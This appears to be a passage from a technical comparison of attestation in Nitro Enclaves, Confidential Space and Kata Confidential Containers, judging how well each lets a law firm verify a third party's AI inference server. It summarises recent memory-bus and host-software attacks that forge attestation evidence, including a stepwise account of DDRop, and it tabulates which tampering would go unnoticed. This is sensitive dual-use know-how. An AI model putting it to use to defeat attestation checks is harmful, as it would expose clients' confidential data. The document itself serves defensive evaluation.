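The fourth step still depends on Google. Pey and colleagues consider an insider who gains access to the store of reference values and adds values for altered firmware. Intel's service would then find the altered firmware's true measurements among the reference values and issue a token. The reviewers recommend requiring several people to approve each change to the reference values.

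The reviewers conclude that an insider at Intel who disabled Intel's checks would still need a partner at Google, so the arrangement protects the firm better against a dishonest Intel than against a dishonest Google. The summary's claim that the design "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google" is stronger than the review's own list of threats supports. The firm could rely less on Google's assurances if Google published every reference value and enough source code for outsiders to reproduce those values.

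Attackers could also target the Experiments program, which receives optional settings for the launcher. An author can withhold authorisation for the settings, but Google's image includes the program regardless. The 54 MB program is written in C++, a language prone to memory errors, and Google built it without several common defences against them. It runs as root with no sandbox. The reviewers worried that an insider could attack programs like this one from Google's internal control network and read the container's memory. The token would look the same, because the machine had still booted the approved image.

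The reviewers assumed Intel TDX was secure and didn't test it, so their favourable verdict depends on hardware that other researchers have since broken.

### Hardware-signed evidence in Kata deployments

Confidential Containers can work without the cloud provider's signature. On AMD SEV-SNP, the guest requests a report from a security co-processor inside the main chip. The co-processor normally signs the report with a key specific to that chip and its firmware version, and the key's certificate chain leads back to AMD. The law firm can check the report with any verifier, including its own. It can also get the guest's expected measurement from whoever builds the guest, who need not be the cloud provider.

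Two kinds of deployment weaken this advantage. In the first, the cloud gives the guest a vTPM, which brings the provider back into the chain of trust. In the second, the small company runs the cluster on its own hardware, so the operator is also the host. The operator then controls the hypervisor and has physical access to the server, which leaves AMD's or Intel's hardware as the firm's only protection.

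### Attacks on the memory bus

Since 2025, researchers have attacked both companies' technologies using interposers, which are small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module.

KU Leuven announced an attack called Battering RAM that used a module costing less than 50 euros. It worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before today's DDR5.

DDR5 offered only brief protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a DDR5 interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The device only reads memory traffic, but Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By watching for repeated values, the researchers recovered the key that certifies a fully updated Intel machine's attestation evidence. They could then sign any TDX report on any computer. They also passed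 off another computer's Nvidia GPU attestation as their own, and ran a language-model application that passed the attestation checks without any hardware protection.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, went further with an interposer that makes writes disappear. Its parts cost $159, and somebody can install it in minutes. The memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP doesn't check that data is current, so when a write vanishes, the processor accepts the old contents. On TDX, the attack works like this:

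1. The attacker, who controls the host, leaves prepared data in a region of memory.
2. Intel's module tries to clear that region for use as a page table, which determines the memory a virtual machine can reach.
3. The interposer drops the clearing writes, so the attacker's data becomes the page table.
4. The attacker's own virtual machine can now reach the record that holds its launch measurement.
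5. It overwrites the measurement with that of a trusted machine, and Intel's module includes the false value in a valid report.

On a Confidential Space machine, the launch measurement covers Google's firmware. If that measurement were forged, rogue firmware could extend the later registers with the hashes of Google's kernel and the reviewed container, making the whole token false. On a Kata guest, a forged launch measurement would hide the fact that the guest never compares its policy with the initdata hash.

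The researchers also switched a victim's machine into debug mode and copied its memory, which works only in TDX's default integrity mode. A stronger optional mode blocks this but doesn't stop the forgery, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Neither manufacturer considers such attacks its responsibility. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical interposers are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same of an earlier physical attack and announces no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

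### Attacks from the host's software

Other recent attacks on AMD SEV-SNP require control of the host's software but no physical access. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop attackers with that control, so these attacks are harder for AMD to dismiss.

Shen and Qin attacked the signing keys of EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. Each chip holds a secret root seed. In simplified form, firmware with security version v gets a key derived from

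H(H(…H(seed)…)), with the hash applied 255 − v times.

Firmware version 5 receives the seed hashed 250 times, and version 6 receives it hashed 249 times. An attacker who breaks into version 5 can hash its value again to get version 4's, but can't reverse a hash to get version 6's. A report signed with the version 6 key should therefore prove that the machine has the newer firmware. Shen and Qin loaded old, vulnerable firmware, ran their own code on the co-processor, and exploited missing write protection on the chip's fuses to extract the seed. With the seed, they could compute the key for every version and forge reports that appear to come from fully updated firmware.

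Two further attacks target the Reverse Map Table, in which SEV-SNP records who owns each page of memory. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, which misroutes memory traffic while the server boots, letting a malicious host read guests' memory and forge reports. Mior has a similar effect but exploits a separate flaw. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the attacker redirects the co-processor's reads and writes to a device they control. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a graphics card as that device, so part of the real table was never set up. They then read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one. They tested one recent EPYC chip and believe two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

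The attack described in *SKYFALL* steals a guest's data but doesn't forge evidence. The hypervisor deliberately makes the guest fail to start, which leaves some of the guest's saved state in the processor's cache. The cache uses a short hash of an address to guess where data is, and *SKYFALL* shows that an attacker can read this leftover state through another address with the same hash. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way on a test machine they had modified to pause at the right moment.

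AMD released firmware for Mior and processor microcode for Skyfall in August 2026. It planned to send server makers the wider firmware updates in November for Skyfall and December for Mior, so many servers may still be unpatched.

### Who needs access, and which systems are exposed

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access, DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
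| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the host | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Seed extraction | Control of the host and its stored firmware | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan |
| Fabricked | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP |
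| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP |

None of these attacks targets Nitro's evidence, because Nitro doesn't rely on TDX or SEV-SNP to keep the host out. That doesn't make Nitro safer, because anyone who controls the hypervisor can already read an enclave's memory. Similarly, Mior's discoverers say that it gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, whose security already depends on the host.

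The attacks on SEV-SNP's table also don't work on Confidential Space machines that use the older AMD SEV, which has no such table. On Intel TDX, DDRop would require both physical access to a server in Google's data centre and control of its software. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. The small company would normally have neither physical access to the server nor control of its software.

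The company could also buy an Intel server, use the TEE.fail attack to extract the server's attestation key in its own office, and sign a report with all the measurements of a genuine Confidential Space machine. Whether it got a token would depend on whether the verifier also checks that the processor belongs to Google. Chuang and colleagues say that some services now check a machine's location or accept only listed processors. The law firm should ask Google or Intel whether its verifier checks who owns the processor.

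Location also matters for connections, because good evidence shows which software a machine runs but not which machine it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying evidence to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine. The flaw affects Edgeless Systems' Contrast, but it isn't clear whether it affects Google's recommended form of channel binding.

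Kata deployments on the company's own hardware are the most exposed, because the company can carry out any attack in the table that applies to its hardware without an accomplice. The firm can require recent firmware versions in the signed report, which should exclude machines without AMD's fixes. That doesn't work for EPYC Milan, where a forged report can show any version, so the firm should refuse those processors. No firmware requirement protects against an interposer. The firm can reduce that risk only by requiring the servers to be in a data centre the company doesn't run, and then it has to trust that data centre's staff.

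## If one part of an inference server changes, which system notices?

To compare the systems, suppose the law firm has reviewed the image built from this file, and the small company then tries to change one part of the server at a time.

```
COPY server          /app/server
COPY prompt.txt      /app/prompt.txt
COPY weights.sha256  /app/weights.sha256
ENV  LOG_PROMPTS="0"
CMD  ["/app/server", "--prompt-file=/app/prompt.txt"]
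```

`prompt.txt` holds the system prompt. The server downloads the model weights when it starts and exits if their hash doesn't match `weights.sha256`. The whole start command is in `CMD` because Nitro's converter doesn't combine `CMD` with `ENTRYPOINT`. The image has no launch policy labels, so Confidential Space applies its defaults.

The firm makes these checks before it sends a prompt:

- For Nitro Enclaves, it compares PCR0 (and PCR1 and PCR2) with the values it got by converting the image itself.
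- For Confidential Space, it requires a `STABLE` Google image, the right `image_digest`, and no overrides of the command or environment.
- For Kata with a strict policy, it checks the guest's launch measurement and the hash of an initdata document. The policy in that document comes from `genpolicy` and allows only this container.
- For Kata with a permissive policy, it makes the same two checks, but the policy resembles Red Hat's sample for version 1.12. It blocks extra commands, log access and policy changes, and allows any container.

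A change is impossible if the system lacks the feature it would alter, and refused if the software inside the machine rejects it. If the server starts, the change is visible when the evidence fails the firm's checks and invisible when the evidence passes.

| Change | Nitro Enclaves | Confidential Space | Kata, strict | Kata, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of server code | Visible | Visible | Refused | Invisible |
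| The start argument | Visible | Refused | Refused | Invisible |
| `LOG_PROMPTS` set to 1 | Visible | Refused | Refused | Invisible |
| `LOG_PROMPTS` left out | Visible | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| The prompt file | Visible | Visible | Refused | Invisible |
| The guest kernel | Visible | Visible, unless Google has approved the new one | Visible | Visible |
| An added Linux capability | Impossible | Refused | Refused | Invisible |
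| A second container | Impossible | Impossible | Refused | Invisible |

The strict column assumes that the policy checks work as intended, which the flaws reported in 2026 show isn't always true.

The table has no row for the weights because the reviewed server checks them itself, whichever system it runs on, and exits if they are wrong. Under the permissive policy, the company can avoid that check by starting a different server.

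### A refusal can become a visible change

The company can get around a refusal by loosening the Kata policy or, in Confidential Space, by adding a launch policy label to the image. The altered server then runs, but its initdata hash or image digest doesn't match the expected value.

A firm that never checks the evidence therefore gets little protection from a refusal. Refusals mainly help a company that makes an honest mistake, because it gets an error at launch instead of a call from a client whose software won't connect.

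### Which kernels does the firm accept?

Nitro's PCR0 covers the whole boot file, so the firm accepts exactly one kernel with its server. In Confidential Space, the digest covers only the container, and the firm accepts any base image that Google still marks `STABLE`. Google releases images monthly and supports each for about six months, so roughly six or more images pass at any time.

The company can switch among these images without failing the firm's policy, although `swversion` shows which one it used. The firm could accept only one of them with a condition in Google Cloud's policy language:

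```
int(assertion.swversion[0]) == 260500
```

The firm would then have to approve each new Google image, as it does each new kernel with Nitro. It would still be trusting Google's claim that version 260500 contains a safe kernel.

Kata's evidence also has separate values for the base and the workload, but the firm can choose the exact base. The firm compares the launch measurement with the one expected for a particular guest, and it can approve a new guest without changing the agent policy.

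That works only if the launch measurement covers the kernel. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of confidential virtual machines at the three largest cloud providers, explain that AMD's launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware. A technique called measured direct boot extends it:

1. The hypervisor hashes the kernel, its command line and the initial ramdisk.
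2. It writes the hashes into a table inside the firmware, which the processor measures.
3. During boot, the firmware hashes each component again and compares the result with the table.

If the hypervisor supplies a false hash, the comparison fails. If it supplies a different kernel with that kernel's correct hash, the table changes, and so does the launch measurement.

Eisoldt and colleagues found that the measurement on AWS's SEV-SNP machines covered the firmware but not the kernel, and that changing the Secure Boot settings didn't affect the measurement. Kata can run a pod in a cloud virtual machine of this kind. If the firm had only AMD's report from such a machine, the kernel cell in both Kata columns would read "Invisible".

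The rest of the strict column would then be unreliable too, because whoever replaced the kernel could also replace the agent.

### Missing settings and extra privileges

Leaving out `LOG_PROMPTS` is the only change in the table that passes the strict Kata policy but not the checks on Nitro or Confidential Space. Neither of those systems has a launch setting that deletes a variable, so the company would have to build a new image. A policy that Contrast generates for Kata doesn't detect the omission.

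The results in the prompt file's row depend on where the company puts the file. If the company delivered it through a Kubernetes ConfigMap, the strict Kata cell would change from "Refused" to "Invisible", because the policy doesn't check the contents of mounted volumes. A change to the prompt would also be invisible on Nitro if the server fetched the prompt from the parent instance.

For the added capability, "Impossible" doesn't mean that Nitro is safer, because Nitro has no container runtime to limit the server's privileges. In Trail of Bits' description of the boot process, `init` starts the server directly, with no step that removes privileges. The server therefore probably has every capability already, and so would an intruder who took control of it. The author can reduce this risk by having the server drop privileges when it starts.

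In Confidential Space, the cell would read "Invisible" if the image's author had allowed extra capabilities.

Whether Kata refuses depends on the generated policy. *Deep Dive*, an article about confidential containers on Azure Kubernetes Service, describes a policy that lists the requests the agent should expect and their parameters. Such a policy can restrict capabilities, because they are among the settings a container runtime passes. However, Edgeless Systems doesn't list capabilities among the things Contrast's policies guarantee. The firm should look for capabilities in the policy before relying on that cell.

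### A container beside the server

In Nitro and Confidential Space, the company could add a second program only by building it into the image, which would change PCR0 in Nitro or the image digest in Confidential Space. Kata is designed to run several containers in one pod, so the policy has to exclude any that don't belong.

Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service* describes a default refusal in which the agent rejects an outsider's container because no rule allows it.

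A policy that keeps no record of earlier requests might still accept a second copy of the reviewed server. The copy would run the same code with the same settings, so the company would gain little from it.

An extra container is much more dangerous under the permissive policy, because the containers in a pod share some resources and the host also chooses the new container's privileges. The company could leave the reviewed server untouched and start a privileged container beside it to read the server's memory or copy its network traffic. The firm would still see the expected launch measurement and initdata hash.

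### One workload or a set of workloads

PCR0 identifies one workload. An initdata hash identifies a policy, and a policy can allow many workloads.

For example, suppose a policy allows two containers, an inference server and a proxy that removes clients' names from prompts, but the policy keeps no record of earlier requests. The host can start no containers, only one of them, or both in either order. All five sequences have the same initdata hash. If the host starts the server alone or before the proxy, the server handles prompts without the proxy for at least some time.

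Confidential Space can also allow several workloads, for instance if the image's labels let the operator choose between two models. But the token includes the operator's choice, so the firm can reject the model it doesn't want. Kata's evidence doesn't show which of the permitted actions the host has taken.

Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, present a Kubernetes system from the company Confidential.ai that builds on Kata. It offers three ways to deal with container images that the guest downloads after launch:

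| What the measured guest contains | What the evidence proves about the image |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted image digests | The guest can run only the images on the list |
| A customer's public key | The guest can run any image that the customer has signed |
| A way to obtain a key for encrypted images | Nothing about which image is running |

A list with one digest comes closest to Nitro's PCR0. Asad and colleagues consider it the strongest guarantee, but they make signing the default for platforms with many customers because every change to a list requires a new measured configuration. If images are verified with a public key instead, anyone who holds the signing key can add any image.

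Encryption keeps the image secret from machines that fail attestation, which is useful when the image contains proprietary code. But the law firm can't tell from the encryption which code will read its contracts.

### Turning a policy into readable claims

To judge a Kata policy, the firm has to read the Rego file behind the hash. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that automates part of this. The prototype relies on the way `genpolicy` builds each policy, combining fixed rules that are the same for every pod with data about the particular pod.

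The prototype checks the processor's evidence and confirms that the initdata hash matches it. It then hashes the fixed rules and compares them with a list of approved versions. Finally, it reads the pod's data and reports the permitted images, the permitted commands and any debug settings as separate claims.

This would let the firm write a condition on the image digest, as it can in Confidential Space, without approving a new hash whenever an unrelated setting changes. If somebody found a flaw in `genpolicy`'s rules, the firm could also remove the flawed version from its approved list and so reject every policy that uses it.

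However, the claims the researchers describe don't include environment variables or capabilities, so they wouldn't reveal that a policy permits `LOG_PROMPTS=1`. Like the policy itself, the claims describe what is permitted, not which containers are running.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues say that Trustee, the attestation software of the Confidential Containers project, currently gives its policies only an opaque digest of the agent policy. But according to the project's documentation, the service puts verified initdata claims in its token. The two may describe different versions, so the firm should look at a real token before writing a condition that depends on those claims.

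### The case for Kata

A complete policy can hold a workload as tightly as PCR0 does, and it can do so for several containers at once. Johnson and colleagues describe such a policy as an inductive proof about every future state of the pod. The argument works like this:

1. The guest starts with no containers and a known policy. The launch measurement and the policy's hash prove this.
2. The agent carries out a request only if the policy accepts it.
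3. If every accepted request leaves a safe pod safe, the pod is still safe after any number of requests.

The firm can therefore check the evidence once and be protected against requests the host makes later. This argument is unnecessary for Nitro and Confidential Space, because the host can't send them a request to start another container.

The third step is the difficult one because starting the server is safe only if the proxy is already running, and a policy can't enforce that unless it keeps a record of earlier requests. For the single test server, a policy without that record is enough as long as the server also handles missing variables safely.

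Kata's support for several containers is an advantage, but the other systems can come close. The author could put the server and the proxy in one image with a script that starts the proxy first. PCR0 or the image digest would then cover both programs and their start order, which Contrast's policies can't enforce. But the two programs would no longer be separate, so every update to the proxy would also produce a new image for the server, and a company that supplied only the proxy could no longer publish its own image and digest for the firm to check.

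### What has to be right

For the strict Kata column to hold, all of the following must be true:

- The launch measurement covers the firmware, kernel and agent, and the firm knows what those programs do.
- The policy fixes the image, command, environment variables, privileges and mounts, and blocks extra commands and policy changes.
- The rules in the policy have no known flaws.
- The firm gets the expected initdata hash from a source other than the operator.
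- Whoever releases prompts or keys compares that hash with the one in the evidence.

The fourth condition is easy to miss because companies usually divide the work differently. CNCF describes a platform team that manages the Kubernetes cluster and adds the initdata configuration, while the application's owner has to verify everything through attestation. That suits a hospital whose own staff do both jobs. In the law firm's case, the platform team is the small company, so the firm has to generate the policy itself or review the one it receives and compute the hash. Edgeless Systems likewise warns that the owner must generate policies in an environment they trust, because a tampered pod definition produces a tampered policy.

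The last condition can fail even in a careful deployment. One example policy for releasing secrets, which Confidential Containers calls more advanced, requires an acceptable overall result and evidence from an AMD SEV-SNP guest but doesn't test the initdata hash. Unless the attestation service tests the hash before giving its result, a pod whose own policy is permissive would receive the secrets too.

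Kulke, an engineer at Microsoft Azure, calls policies a workable solution but ends his talk by suggesting that they are "maybe not fully adequate". One of his concerns, which applies to all four columns of the table, is that an inference server can run for weeks and launch measurements don't reveal an attack during that time. He proposes measuring the machine repeatedly while it runs.

### Published comparisons

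None of the published comparisons runs the same container on all three systems and changes it one part at a time. They are mostly about whom the customer has to trust. The table therefore combines each system's documented behaviour with results from separate experiments.

Eisoldt and colleagues exclude two of the three systems because they assume that the cloud provider may be hostile. They leave out Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider, and Confidential Space because, as they describe it, it ran on AMD SEV and relied on Google's vTPM. The second reason no longer applies to every Confidential Space machine, since the service now also supports Intel TDX.

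They did examine Azure's confidential containers, which use the design that Johnson and colleagues describe. The customer can verify the policy's hash, but Microsoft supplies the guest that enforces the policy and hadn't published the guest's source code. Nobody outside Microsoft could reproduce the guest's measurement, so customers had to trust that the guest obeyed the policy. This is the clearest published example of a strict policy enforced by software that the customer can't check.

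Practical CoCo's *Platform Baselines*, an online guide from 2026, scores the parts of each platform that the provider controls. It gives higher attestation scores to systems in which a chip maker signs the evidence and the provider interferes less:

| Platform | Attestation | Firmware |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A1: AWS signs the evidence | R0: closed source |
| Google Cloud with Intel TDX | A2: Intel signs, but Google's hypervisor controls the launch | R0: closed source |
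| The customer's own TDX or SEV-SNP hardware | A3: direct evidence from the chip | R0 to R4, depending on the build |

Like Eisoldt and colleagues, the guide says that Nitro's evidence depends entirely on AWS. Both also report that AWS uses closed-source tools to modify the operating system on its SEV-SNP machines, and that AMD's measurement doesn't cover the change. NitroTPM attestation, which AWS introduced six months after *SoK* appeared, does measure the boot image. Eisoldt and colleagues would probably still reject it, because they had already excluded NitroTPM for requiring trust in AWS's hypervisor.

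The guide gives its top score to privately owned hardware, which makes sense when the customer owns the servers. In the law firm's case, the small company would own the servers and could attack the chips. Asad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that whoever houses the servers won't attack them physically, even if the same company runs an untrusted hypervisor.

Asad and colleagues accept a policy's measured list of images as proof of which images a pod can run. Eisoldt and colleagues add the condition that the customer must be able to verify the software that enforces the policy.
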